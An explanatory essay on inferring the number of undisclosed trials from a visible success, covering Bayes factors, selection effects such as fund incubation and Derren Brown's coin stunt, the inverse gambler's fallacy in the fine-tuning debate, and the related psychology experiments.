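# Inferring the Number of Undisclosed Trials from Filtered Results

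## What can a visible success say about trials nobody has shown?

People often see a successful result without seeing how many attempts were made. A fund company advertises one excellent year, a laboratory publishes one striking result, or a friend posts a video of one perfect throw. The viewer may wonder how many other funds, experiments or throws there were, and whether the success is evidence about their number. Statisticians have worked on a practical version of this question, estimating how many studies were never published. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s over whether one improbable event can be evidence that many others happened. Much of their disagreement is about how the observer came to see the success.

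A *trial* is one attempt, reported or not, that could have produced the outcome of interest. A *success* is a trial that did produce it, such as a double six or a statistically significant finding. The *success rate*, p, is the probability that a single trial succeeds, and N is the total number of trials, seen and unseen. The *filter* is the process that determines which trials an observer sees.

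Some mutual fund companies use a practice called incubation, in which they start several funds privately, run them for an evaluation period, and open only some of them to the public. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5% after adjustment for risk, but that this advantage disappeared once the funds opened. *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds. One of them returned 30 percent and attracted more than $2 billion from investors, but its performance in public was mediocre. According to *Star Creation*, a legal article on incubation, companies quietly close the poor performers and do not tell investors about the selection. Investors could not tell from the 30 percent return that N was about twelve.

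The British illusionist Derren Brown used the same trick on television, with a coin. NRICH's *The Derren Brown Coin Flipping Scam* explains that he flipped a coin on camera until ten heads in a row came up, then broadcast only the last ten flips, so he appeared to have succeeded at the first attempt. The chance of getting ten heads in the first ten flips is 1 in 1,024. Someone who keeps flipping until the run appears needs 2,046 flips on average. Brown was unlucky and took far longer. Den of Geek's *Derren Brown’s 11 best TV stunts* puts the filming at nine hours, and NRICH puts it at about ten.

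An estimate of the number of attempts means little until we define an attempt. If Brown had flipped in separate blocks of ten, each block would be a trial, and he would have needed 1,024 blocks on average, or 10,240 flips, to get one that was all heads. Flipping continuously takes fewer flips on average because a run of ten heads can begin at any flip.

### One roll or a hundred

In an example simple enough to calculate exactly, someone has rolled a pair of fair dice either once or 100 times. You consider both possibilities equally likely, so each has a *prior* probability (its probability before you learn anything about the results) of 50%.

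Now you learn only that at least one roll was a double six. The next step is to ask how probable that would be if there had been one roll, and if there had been 100. Statisticians call the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true the *likelihood* of that hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls this an unfortunate choice of word, and it is misleading, because a hypothesis can predict the evidence well, and so have a high likelihood, but still be improbable.

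With one roll, the likelihood is 1/36, or about 0.028. With 100 rolls it is easiest to work out the chance of no double six at all and subtract. Each roll misses with probability 35/36, and the rolls are independent, so all 100 miss with probability (35/36)^100, which is about 0.06. The likelihood is therefore

1 − (35/36)^100 ≈ 0.94.

The ratio of the two likelihoods, 0.94 to 0.028, is about 34. This is the *Bayes factor*, and it measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the rule for using it:

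posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

Odds are a probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and "posterior" means after the evidence. You began with odds of 1 to 1, and the evidence raises them to 34 to 1 in favour of 100 rolls, a probability of 97%. On Kass and Raftery's rough verbal scale, a Bayes factor between 20 and 150 counts as strong evidence.

You can check the formula by counting cases. Suppose the set-up is repeated 7,200 times, half with one roll and half with 100. About 100 of the 3,600 single rolls come up double six, and about 3,385 of the 3,600 series of 100 rolls contain at least one double six. You would therefore hear of a double six in about 3,485 repetitions, and 97% of those had 100 rolls.

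Suppose instead that you hear no news, but walk into the room, watch a single roll, and see it land double six. Suppose also that you were going to watch exactly one roll under either hypothesis, and that how the dice would land did not affect which roll you saw. The roll you watch then has a 1/36 probability of coming up double six, whether it is the only roll or one of 100. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the probability of 100 rolls stays at 50%. In the imaginary 7,200 repetitions, you would watch a double six about 100 times in each half. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the name "inverse gambler's fallacy" to the mistake of concluding from the watched roll that there were probably many others.

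The proviso about watching exactly one roll matters. If you had looked in at a random moment during a long afternoon, finding any roll in progress would favour the longer series, since 100 rolls take up more of the afternoon than one does. But that evidence would come from the timing, so a double three would have been equally good evidence.

An inference has to use the *total evidence*, meaning everything the observer knows, including how the result reached them. This is why the person who watched the roll may infer less than the person who knows only that at least one double six occurred, even though the watcher knows that too. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, illustrates this with a snake. That a snake is slithering toward you is some evidence that you are about to die. If you know it is a corn snake, which is harmless, the description "a snake" is still true,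 but reasoning from it alone would be a mistake. Similarly, "some roll was a double six" is true for the person in the room, but it leaves out that the roll they watched could as easily have been anything else.

The 97% also depends on the assumption that you would have heard of a double six whenever there was one. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, points out that textbook examples about conditional probability usually assume that whatever is true is also discovered. Statisticians by default assume that the observed items are a random sample. Bradley suspects that this mismatch accounts for much of the philosophical disagreement. The dice make that plausible, because the two assumptions give different answers for the same double six without any error in the arithmetic.

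### Eddington's net

A *selection effect* is a difference that the filter causes between what an observer sees and what happened. The standard illustration comes from the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington's *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939). An ichthyologist casts a net into the ocean and concludes from the catch that no sea-creature is less than two inches long and that all sea-creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller creatures, which this net cannot catch. The ichthyologist replies, "What my net can't catch isn't fish" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes*).

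The philosopher C. D. Broad explained in *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science* that Eddington held some laws of physics to reflect the senses and intellects of physicists, much as the minimum size of the fish caught reflects the mesh of the net. Someone who had noticed the mesh could have deduced the "law" about size without going fishing. Later writers have mostly used the net to make the more modest point that the same catch can be good evidence or no evidence, depending on the net used.

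Kotzen explains this in terms of likelihoods, using a pond that contains either mostly large fish or mostly small ones and a net that brings up exactly one fish per throw. Suppose 90% of the fish are large in the first kind of pond and 10% in the second. With a fine net, the probability of catching a large fish is 0.9 in the first pond and 0.1 in the second, so catching one gives a Bayes factor of 9 in favour of mostly large fish. But if small fish slip through the holes, the one fish caught is certain to be large in either pond, so both likelihoods are 1 and the catch is not evidence about the pond. This depends on every throw succeeding. If the net could come up empty, catching anything would be more probable in the pond with mostly large fish, so a catch would still be some evidence for that pond.

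An example of Bradley's extends the lesson of Eddington's net from the kind of fish there are to the number of unseen trials. A coin toss decides whether an urn receives one ball or two, and a further toss for each ball decides whether it is big or small. In the first version, someone opens a small hole, which lets out a small ball if there is one and otherwise nothing. A small ball comes out with probability 1/2 if the urn holds one ball and 3/4 if it holds two, so seeing a small ball raises the probability of two balls from 50% to 60%. In the second version, the hole is large and one ball comes out at random. It is small with probability 1/2 however many balls there are, so the probability of two stays at 50%. Someone who saw only the small ball could not tell which calculation to do.

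People overlook even simple filters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* quotes a story that Francis Bacon told in 1620. A man in a temple is shown a picture of people who escaped shipwreck after making vows to the gods, and he asks where the people who drowned after their vows are painted. Bostrom also gives a less obvious example from finance. The best long-run data on stocks come from the American and British exchanges, which have traded continuously for over a century. Wars, revolutions and currency collapses wiped out exchanges elsewhere and broke their records. An investor who studies only the two survivors will tend to overestimate what stocks return.

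### Prior, success rate and filter

To draw a conclusion about N from a visible success, an observer needs a prior over N, a success rate and a model of the filter.

The dice example used an artificially simple prior, with two possible values of N at even odds. If you had instead given 100 rolls a probability of 1%, the same news, with the same Bayes factor of 34, would have raised it only to about 25%. In real cases N can be any whole number, and the prior has to spread over all of them. Background knowledge can help a good deal in choosing that prior. A friend with a free afternoon could easily have thrown a ball at a hoop 100 times, while a laboratory whose experiment takes two years and a large team cannot have run it 100 times in secret.

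Learning that at least one trial succeeded is stronger evidence of many trials when success is rare, up to a limit. A single flip of a fair coin lands heads half the time, and 100 flips almost always include at least one head, so learning that heads came up favors 100 flips over one by a Bayes factor of only about 2. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance per trial, the factor is just under 100, and no event can raise it above 100. Bradley derives the corresponding result for two trials against one, in an argument about universes that uses the same arithmetic. If one and two trials start out equally likely and each trial succeeds with probability p, learning of a success lowers the probability of a single trial to 1/(3 − p), which falls toward one third as p shrinks but never below it.

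Often nobody knows the success rate p, and small errors in it matter. NRICH considers a coin doctored to land heads 55% of the time. The chance of ten heads in ten flips rises from about 0.0010 to 0.0025, and in a simulation the average wait for ten heads in a row was 881 flips, compared with 2,046 for a fair coin. A viewer who wrongly believed the coin was fair would guess more than twice as many flips as someone who knew it was biased. The problem is worse for investors, who cannot tell from a return alone whether the success rate was high or the number of trials was large. An excellent year might come from one skilled manager or from the luckiest of a dozen ordinary ones.

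In the dice example, the filter made the difference between 97% and 50%, with the prior and the success rate held fixed. The filter is also what people seem most inclined to leave out. An archival study in Koehler and Mercer's *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (2009) found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentile, so companies were advertising their better funds. But in an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals responded to advertised returns as though nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection transparent. In a second experiment, with a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the wider set of funds could correct the error. Koehler and Mercer concluded that people generally understand how selection works and what selected data are worth, but tend not to think about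 the funds they have not been shown.

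## When is it a fallacy to infer many trials from one unlikely result?

*The inverse gambler's fallacy* (Hacking, 1987) describes a gambler who walks into a room just as someone is about to roll a pair of dice. An onlooker asks whether this is the first roll of the night or whether there have been many already. The gambler asks to see the roll before betting on the answer, and the onlooker agrees. The dice come up double six, and the gambler infers from this that there have probably been quite a few rolls already.

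The kibitzer's agreement gave the gambler no information about N. The gambler is in the same position as the person who walked in and watched a single roll, and should keep the same prior over N.

In the ordinary gambler's fallacy, a player thinks a success is due after a long run without one. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) gives the example of someone who has watched 35 throws without a double six and believes that the next throw has a better than 1/36 chance of producing one. The player may be misapplying the fact that 36 throws have a 64% chance of including at least one double six. But that figure applies before the series begins. After 35 misses, only one throw is left, and its chance of being a double six is 1/36.

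The inverse fallacy applies the same false belief to past rolls. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* traces it to the assumption that a double six is more likely if many rolls came before it. If that were true, the gambler in Hacking's story would be reasoning correctly. Some machines do produce more faulty parts as they wear out, and a faulty part from such a machine is evidence that it has been running for a long time. So it can be valid to infer the number of earlier trials from one result, but not with dice, because their odds do not change from roll to roll.

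### Wheeler's universes and Carter's

Hacking's real subject was cosmology. Some physical constants, such as the strength of gravity and the mass of the electron, apparently had to fall within very narrow ranges for life to be possible. If the early universe had expanded slightly faster, matter would have thinned out before galaxies could form, and if it had expanded slightly more slowly, it would have collapsed within a fraction of a second. Some people take this *fine-tuning* as evidence of a designer. Others reply that there may be a great many universes whose constants vary at random. With enough universes, at least one would probably permit life, and observers could exist only in a universe that did. In this argument, our universe is the visible success and N is the number of universes.

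Hacking considered two versions of the reply. In one, associated with the physicist John Wheeler, universes come one after another, each expanding from a big bang and then collapsing into a new big bang that resets the constants at random. In the other, which Hacking attributed to the physicist Brandon Carter, all possible universes exist together. Hacking thought that anyone who explained our universe by Wheeler's sequence was making the gambler's mistake, because earlier universes don't change the chance that a given bounce produces constants like ours. He thought Carter's version avoided the mistake because, if every possible universe exists and ours is possible, it follows by logic alone that ours exists.

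Few philosophers have accepted this distinction. Van Brakel (1988), an early critic, imagined in *Is Our Universe a Mere Fluke?* a deity who makes universes by drawing coloured balls from an urn. At first she draws them one at a time, but later she uses a very large number of hands at once. Each universe is equally a matter of chance by either method, so van Brakel saw no logical difference between Wheeler's hypothesis and Carter's.

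That seems right about timing, but Hacking's distinction depended more on completeness. Carter's collection includes every possible universe, whereas the deity's simultaneous draws are still a random sample that could miss a universe like ours. But the distinction is hard to defend. A Wheeler sequence could be long enough to make a life-permitting universe 99.9999% likely, and it would be odd if an inference that is worthless at 99.9999% became sound at 100%.

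### This universe or some universe

The philosopher Roger White also treated the two versions alike, but argued in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes* (2000) that both fail. Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, gives a clear restatement of the argument. Call our universe α, and suppose that a big bang has n equally probable outcomes, only one of which permits life. A universe is then like a die with n sides. There are two ways to describe what we have learned from fine-tuning:

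- E: α permits life.
- E′: some universe permits life.

The probability of E′ is 1/n if there is one universe and 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k if there are k universes, by the same calculation as for at least one double six. With a million possible outcomes and a million universes, the second probability is about 0.63, so someone who learned only E′ would have a Bayes factor of about 632,000 in favour of a million universes over one.

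By contrast, the probability of E, that α permits life, is 1/n whether α is the only universe or there are a million others, because α has one big bang and the big bangs of other universes don't influence it. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, as it was for the roll that the gambler watched.

We know E, and E′ follows from it, so White argues that the requirement of total evidence forbids setting E aside and reasoning from the weaker E′. In White's example, White feels sick one morning, and someone suggests that Adam may have got drunk last night. White objects that Adam's drinking would not make White feel sick. The other person replies that it would make it more likely that *someone in the room* feels sick, and someone in the room does.

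An example with invented numbers shows why the reply is plainly bad. Suppose White and Adam are the only people in the room, each has a 10% chance of feeling sick on an ordinary morning, and a night of drinking would raise Adam's chance to 90%. The probability that someone feels sick is 0.91 if Adam got drunk and 0.19 if not, which gives a Bayes factor of nearly 5. But White knows that he himself feels sick. His chance of that was 10% whether or not Adam got drunk, so the Bayes factor for what he knows is 1.

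E′ does count as evidence for many trials, but the rest of what we know cancels it. In the dice example, there was either one roll or 100. Hearing that there was at least one double six favours 100 rolls by a factor of 34. You then learn that the opening roll, which would have happened in either case, was a double six. If there was only one roll, this was already certain, so its probability was 1. If there were 100, any of them might have produced the double six you heard about, and the probability that the opening roll did so was only about 1/34. The combined factor is 34 × 1/34 = 1, the same as if you had watched the opening roll and heard nothing else.

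White's argument also applies to Carter's hypothesis that every possible universe exists. The hypothesis makes E′ certain, but leaves open which of those universes α is. Similarly, if a whole pack is dealt to 52 players, someone is sure to get the ace of spades, but your chance of getting it is 1/52, the same as if you drew one card and the rest stayed in the pack. Holding the ace is therefore no evidence about whether anyone else has a card.

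One way to resist is to deny that α could have had different constants. Goff calls this the Essentialist Response and finds versions of it in work by Rodney Holder, Cory Juhl, Graham Oppy, and Neil Manson and Michael Thrush. If having these constants is part of what makes a universe α, then α could not have been lifeless. Only α's existence was left to chance, and more universes mean more chances for one of them to be α. Bradley makes a similar point about the chance that our universe exists. In the card example, this response treats us as the ace of spades waiting to be dealt, whereas White treats us as a player waiting for a card.

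Goff replies that the multiverse theory most discussed by physicists does not allow the Essentialist Response. That theory combines string theory with eternal inflation, in which some part of space is always expanding and new universes keep forming. On Goff's reading, a universe in this theory could have had different constants. The Essentialist Response remains open to anyone with a different theory of universes, so White's conclusion depends on a claim about the identity of universes that the dice example cannot settle.

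Goff reports that other critics, Peter Epstein and also Manson and Thrush, have offered counterexamples to the requirement of total evidence itself, and that Paul Draper has answered them. Palonen (2008), reviewing the wider debate in *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning*, also sided with White. Palonen compared four approaches and found the one based on "some universe" inadequate, because many universes do not predict the fine-tuning of *this* universe any better than one does. The most common objection to Hacking and White is that the gambler could have seen any roll, whereas nobody could have seen a lifeless universe. The answer to this objection depends on exactly how the filter works. The phrase "this universe" adds a complication, because it means the one we are in, which makes E partly evidence about our own location.

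### Less surprising, but no better supported

White argued that a hypothesis can make an event less surprising without being supported by it. On this view, it is a mistake to infer, as many people do, that countless other universes probably exist from the feeling that they would make fine-tuning less astonishing.

A bet about paintballs shows how. You are standing in a field in total darkness, so you cannot tell whether you are alone or in a crowd with 99 other people. A coin toss decided which. Someone far away fires one paintball at random, and it hits you. If you were alone, you might suspect that somebody had aimed at you. In a crowd, the hit would seem less remarkable, since the paintball could easily have hit someone, and it happened to be you. But should you now bet that you are in a crowd?

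Suppose that each person in the field has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one hit, regardless of who else is there. In 200,000 repetitions, you would be alone about 100,000 times and in the crowd about 100,000 times, and you would take about 100 hits in each situation. If you bet on the crowd every time you were hit, you would win about half your bets. An observer who learned only that *somebody* had been hit would win far more often with the same bet, because somebody is hit about 10,000 times with a crowd and about 100 times without one.

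The even split assumes that you are equally likely to be hit whether you are alone or in the crowd. If the shooter could see in the dark and always hit somebody, you would certainly be hit if alone, but would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being hit in the crowd. You should then bet heavily that you were alone, even though being hit would feel less personal in a crowd. White's argument about universes depends on the same condition, which he satisfies by assuming that each big bang is independent of the others.

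*The Fine-Tuning Argument* holds that Hacking's diagnosis still stands. It also agrees with the philosopher D. H. Mellor that a multiverse would, if anything, make fine-tuning more puzzling.

### Do people commit the fallacy?

The philosophers argued over whether cosmologists had committed the fallacy, but they had little evidence that anyone commits it about ordinary things. Oppenheimer and Monin (2009) looked for such evidence in *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*. They asked 108 Stanford undergraduates to imagine walking into a room and seeing a man flip a coin five times. One group read that all five flips came up heads, and the other that three were heads and two were tails. Both groups then estimated how many times the man had flipped the coin before they came in. The students who read about five heads estimated 16.2 flips on average, and the others estimated 8.7.

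People who walk in on something at a random moment have usually missed part of it, so it was reasonable to estimate that there had been earlier flips. The mistake was to let that estimate depend on how the coin landed.

In a second experiment, 80 students imagined passing a man rolling dice in a casino. Those who saw three sixes on three dice estimated an average of 34.2 earlier rolls. Those who saw two sixes on two dice estimated 10.6, and those who saw two sixes and a three on three dice estimated 3.2. But a double six is twice as likely as two sixes and a three, so the students were responding to how unusual a result looked, not how improbable it was. Oppenheimer and Monin connect this with a tendency to expect even short random sequences to look random.

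Perhaps the students only gave different numbers because the survey demanded a number. To check, Oppenheimer and Monin gave 31 people at Princeton two versions of the dice story, so that anyone who thought the result irrelevant could write the same answer twice. Half of them did. The averages still differed, at 20.4 earlier rolls before three sixes and 12.7 before a two, a four and a five. (The paper describes this as more than three times as many, but these averages make it about 1.6 times.)

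The dice result has replicated well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014), which retested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples, repeated the comparison between three sixes and two sixes with a three. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, close to the original 0.69, and was statistically significant in 30 of the 36 samples.

A third experiment by Oppenheimer and Monin used 15 stories from everyday life. The median estimate was that a man who won the lottery had bought 150 tickets before, and that a man who did not win had bought 11. For a man who ate undercooked meat, the median estimate was that he had never done so before if he got sick, and that he had done so three times if he stayed well. This reversal fits the general pattern, because participants rated getting sick as more likely than staying well.

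The everyday stories are weaker evidence of a fallacy than the dice, though. Participants also estimated more previous trips for a man who caught a very large fish than for one who caught only small ones. That may be sensible, since experienced anglers probably catch bigger fish. In fishing or golf, as with the worn machine, the number of earlier trials can affect the success rate, and when it does, a success is evidence of many trials.

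### A filter the participants may have assumed

The dice and coin answers would also be reasonable if participants had imagined a different filter. If the man meant to keep flipping until he got five heads in a row, and you saw the final five flips, the heads would be evidence of a long session. Oppenheimer and Monin reply that in their story the man had no such goal and the participant walked in by chance. Matthews (2010), in *The gambler’s fallacy in retrospect*, notes that some participants may have misread the question anyway and estimated how long it would take to get the result.

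Oppenheimer and Monin ran simulations of those waits, which allow a rough test of the idea.

| What participants saw | Average estimate of earlier rolls | Median number of rolls needed to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Three sixes on three dice | 34.2 | 150 |
| Two sixes on two dice | 10.6 | 25 |
| Two sixes and a three on three dice | 3.2 | 51 |

If all participants had been estimating how long they would have to wait for a result, two sixes and a three should have produced higher estimates than a double six, but it produced the lowest estimates of all. So participants cannot all have been estimating waits, at least not accurately.

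An unlikely result can still suggest many trials if someone might have been trying to get it. Someone might well set out to roll three sixes, but nobody sets out to roll two sixes and a three. Suppose that, before looking, you think there is a 1% chance that the man rolls until he gets three sixes and you see only that final roll. Otherwise you see an ordinary roll, which has a 1 in 216 chance of being three sixes. When three sixes appear, the probability that he was trying for them rises from 1% to 69%, and a long session becomes much more likely. Participants who reasoned this way would have been overriding the story they were told, but in real casinos it would often be good reasoning.

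Matthews tried to avoid the problem by asking a different question. In a study of 207 people, some read that a fair coin had landed heads four times in a row and judged how the flip *before* the streak had come out. Others judged the *next* flip. On average, both groups leaned toward tails by about the same amount. Two other groups answered the same questions about a basketball player's successful shots and showed no overall lean.

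Matthews considered this task immune to the misreading, but that isn't quite true for the flip before the streak. If someone stops flipping at the first run of four heads, any flip just before the run must have been tails, because otherwise the run would have been complete one flip sooner. No such assumption can justify expecting tails on the next flip, where tails has a 50% chance however the streak came about. People leaned toward tails just as much on that flip, so at least some of the lean seems to be a mistake about coins. Still, the most common answer in all four groups was that heads and tails were equally likely.

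## How does the way a result was found change the inference?

Some participants in the experiments may have imagined a man who keeps flipping until he gets a run of heads, though Hacking's story has no such man. In 1988, replies to Hacking by John Leslie, P. J. McGrath and M. A. B. Whitaker deliberately added something similar to the story. They independently objected that Hacking had left out a selection effect, since nobody could have seen a universe without life.

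To bring the story closer to cosmology, suppose the gambler has to wait outside and knows that a doorman will open the door only when a double six has just come up. Once inside, the gambler sees what Hacking's gambler saw, a pair of dice showing two sixes, but now has good reason to think that there have been quite a few rolls, because with only one roll the door would probably have stayed shut.

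On this view, fine-tuning can be evidence for many universes. Juhl (2005) later reached the same conclusion in *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'*. Juhl agreed with Hacking that some inferences of this kind are fallacious, but held that Hacking and White were wrong to include the argument for many universes.

### McGrath's sleeper

McGrath's reply, *The inverse gambler's fallacy and cosmology* (1988), uses an example with a nap instead of a door. A woman later writers call Jane falls asleep at the start of a dice session, having asked the players to wake her only when a double six first comes up. When she wakes, how many rolls should she think there have been?

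The probability that 24 rolls in a row all miss is (35/36)^24, or about 0.51. There is therefore roughly an even chance that the roll that woke Jane was the 25th or a later one, which makes 25 a reasonable middle estimate. (The average is higher, at 36, because a few waits are very long.)

White added the correction that the figure of 25 holds only if it was almost certain beforehand that enough rolls would take place. If the players had agreed to give up after ten rolls, Jane should think it slightly more likely than not that there had been five or fewer.

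When White's condition does hold, Jane learns very little by waking. If the players were certain to go on until they got a double six, she was certain to wake, and she could have worked out the figure of 25 before she lay down from what she knew of the players' rule. Waking is evidence about the number of rolls only if she might have slept through. If she thinks the players were equally likely to have planned one roll or 100, she learns from waking only that there was at least one double six, and this raises the probability of the longer session from 50% to 97%.

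### Whose double six wakes Jane?

White answered the 1988 replies with two more versions of the nap, which Goff retells. In Case B, an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once, simultaneously, and somebody wakes Jane if any player rolls a double six. In Case B\*, Jane is one of several sleepers, each with her own partner among the players, and a sleeper wakes only if her partner rolls a double six.

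Suppose there is either one player or 100, with even odds, and Jane knows that she would have taken part either way. In Case B, she learns from waking only that somebody rolled a double six, so the Bayes factor in favour of 100 players is 34, as it was for 100 rolls. In Case B\*, she wakes with probability 1/36 however many players there are, so the factor is 1. With 100 players, somebody will very probably wake, but it will usually be someone other than Jane.

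In both Case B and Case B\*, Jane can wake only if somebody rolled a double six. The 1988 replies stressed that we could not have observed a failure, but Case B\* shows that this alone does not make a success evidence of many trials. White explained what Case B\* lacks by distinguishing two selection effects. In Goff's wording, the *mere selection effect* is that if we exist, there is a fine-tuned universe, and the *converse selection effect* is that if there is a fine-tuned universe, we exist. For Jane, the mere selection effect is that if she wakes, somebody rolled a double six, which is true in both cases. The converse is that if somebody rolled a double six, she wakes, which is true only in Case B. A set-up has a converse selection effect when a success on any trial, not just one particular trial, would have led to the observation.

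That strict condition is stronger than the inference needs. Suppose the 100 players sit at ten tables of ten, and Jane wakes if anyone at her own table rolls a double six. Nine out of ten double sixes now happen at other tables and don't wake her. She still wakes with probability 0.25 if there are 100 players, compared with 1/36 if there is only one, at her table. The Bayes factor is almost 9, which raises the probability of 100 players from 50% to about 90%. Bradley's weaker form of the converse selection effect, that you are more likely to wake if there are other rolls than if there are none, covers this case. The weaker form is the one to use, because a Bayes factor above 1 requires only that more trials make the observation more probable.

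White's view is that we stand to other universes as Jane stands to the other players in Case B\*.

### Bradley's urn and three dice cases

Bradley agrees that Hacking's gambler makes a mistake but explains it differently. In the 2009 paper, Bradley divides the history of an observation into two stages. An *ontic* process determines what exists, such as the number and sizes of the balls in an urn. An *epistemic* process then determines which of them somebody sees. The total evidence therefore always includes both E and the process by which somebody learned it.

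Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, points out that Hacking skipped the second stage in 1967, treating the step from "E is true" to "someone has learned E" as a "trifling idealization". Two decades later, Hacking's critics argued that the gambler's case and the cosmologist's differ at this step.

Bradley's urn example keeps the ontic process fixed and varies the epistemic one. The urn holds either one ball or two. With the small hole, the likelihood of seeing a small ball is 1/2 if the urn holds one ball and 3/4 if it holds two, so seeing one raises the probability of two balls to 60%. With the large hole, both likelihoods are 1/2. A second ball still makes it more likely that the urn contains a small one, but when the urn holds one ball of each size, the small one comes out only half the time, which exactly cancels that advantage.

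Bradley calls the small hole a *biased* procedure because it selects only objects with a certain property, and the large hole a *random* procedure because it gives every object the same chance of being selected. Bradley's rule of thumb is that finding an object with the property is evidence for a larger population if the procedure was biased toward that property, but not if it was random.

Bradley applies the rule to three cases, H for Hacking, G for McGrath and W for White. In each of them the players roll a pair of dice either once or a million times. The table adds the likelihoods to Bradley's verdicts, using 1/36 as the chance of a double six. (Bradley's own note uses 1/6, a slip that does not change any of the verdicts.)

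| Case | How you come to see a double six | Bradley's description of the procedure | Likelihood of one roll | Likelihood of a million rolls | Evidence for a million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | You walk in just before a roll and watch it | Random | 1/36 | 1/36 | No |
| G | You wake only if a double six comes up | Biased toward double six | 1/36 | Almost 1 | Yes, by a factor of 36 |
| W | You wake only if your own partner rolls a double six | Biased toward your roll being a double six | 1/36 | 1/36 | No |

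Bradley adds that the bias need not be total. Suppose the urn has a large hole, but small balls slip out more easily, so that when there is one of each, the small one comes out two times in three. The probability that a small ball comes out is then 7/12 if the urn holds two balls, still more than the 1/2 if it holds one, so seeing a small ball raises the probability of two balls from 50% to 54%.

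### Does it matter which roll it was?

Hacking and White attribute the gambler's mistake to reasoning from "some roll was a double six" when the evidence was the more specific "this roll was a double six". Bradley replies that only the procedure matters, not how specific the evidence is.

The argument for this is Case G. When you wake, you can name the roll that woke you Alpha. You then know that Alpha was a double six, which is as specific as what Hacking's gambler knows, yet your evidence does favour a million rolls.

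Bradley's explanation is that a million rolls make it more likely that Alpha happened at all. Alpha might have been the 50th roll, for example, and if there had been only one roll there would have been no 50th. The waking rule then makes you more likely to see Alpha, a double six, than the ordinary rolls around it. This is consistent with a pair of dice having a 1/36 chance of landing double six however many other rolls there are, because that figure applies to a roll that somebody picks out in advance, knowing that it will take place, and you named Alpha only after it had woken you.

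Describing a result vaguely does not make it evidence of more trials if the procedure that found it was random. Suppose Hacking's gambler watches one roll, sees a double six, and tells a friend only that "some roll tonight was a double six". If the friend knows how the gambler found out, the friend has no more reason than the gambler to think the session was long.

Bradley is right about expressions like "this roll" and "Alpha", which don't indicate where in the series the roll came. Other specific information can make a great difference. If the players in Case G wake you at the first double six and then tell you that it was the opening roll, the Bayes factor falls from 36 back to 1, just as it fell from 34 to 1 for someone who heard of a double six and then learned the same thing. If they tell you instead that it was the 50th roll, you know there was more than one roll. The waking rule is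 the same throughout, so the procedure is not all that matters. It also matters whether what you know about the trial shows that it would have happened anyway.

A similar dispute concerns a comparison by the astronomer Martin Rees. A customer who finds a suit that fits would be amazed if the shop sold only one size, but not if it stocked every size. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* objects that we need to explain why the particular suit in front of the customer fits, not why some suit in the shop does. Rees's story does not settle which of these needs explaining, because it leaves out how the customer found the suit. Suppose any given suit has a 1 in 20 chance of fitting and the shop has either one suit or 20. Finding a fit favours 20 suits by a factor of about 13 if the customer was going to try on every suit, but favours neither number if the customer was going to try on only one.

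### Biased procedures that reveal nothing about N

In a note to the 2009 paper, Bradley admits an exception to the rule of thumb. A procedure might pick one object at random, report it if it has the right property, and otherwise report nothing. This procedure is biased by Bradley's definition because it reports only successes.

Suppose a casino employee picks one of the day's rolls at random from the security video and phones you only if it was a double six. The probability of a call is 1/36 whether there was one roll or a million. The call is therefore no evidence about N, even though you could only have been called about a double six.

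Bradley sets the exception aside, arguing that we are unlikely to have come to observe our universe by such a strange procedure. But the procedure in Case W is much the same. Only one roll, your partner's, could have led you to see anything, and you see it only if it is a double six. Bradley keeps Case W in line with the rule by describing the procedure as biased toward *your roll* being a double six, and not toward double sixes in general. By the 2009 definition, though, it is biased toward double sixes in general too, since you can observe nothing else. White claims that our universe is like Case W. Bradley's reply to White therefore depends on separate arguments against that claim, because a universe like Case W would also fit the definition of bias.

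An example in *The Fine-Tuning Argument* leads to the same conclusion. It keeps Bradley's balls but puts the second ball, if there is one, in its own urn. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, explains that the observer has access to one fixed urn, that only small balls can come out of it, and that it produces a small ball half the time whether or not there is another urn. A small ball is therefore no evidence about the number of urns, even though the hole is as selective as Bradley's small hole.

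In the 2012 paper, Bradley calls a procedure biased toward a property if it is certain to select an object with that property whenever there is one, and acknowledges in a footnote that the earlier paper defined bias differently. The employee no longer counts as biased, because picking one roll out of a million means missing nearly all the double sixes. The change replaces a definition that resembles White's mere selection effect, where whatever you see must be a success, with one that resembles the converse selection effect, where you will see a success if there is one. Bradley therefore nearly agrees with White about which filters turn a success into evidence of many trials, though they still disagree about which filter applies to us.

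Even the new definition does not settle what a result is evidence for unless we also know how the population came about. In another of Bradley's examples, the urn always contains a small ball, and any second ball is big. A small hole will let out a small ball whether the urn contains one ball or two, so seeing a small ball is not evidence for two balls, although the procedure is biased. With a large hole, a small ball is certain to come out if it is the only ball and has a probability of 1/2 if there are two. This result therefore raises the probability of *one* ball from 50% to 67%, although the procedure is random. Bradley's rule of thumb assumes that there might have been no success to find, which is false here because the urn always contains a small ball.

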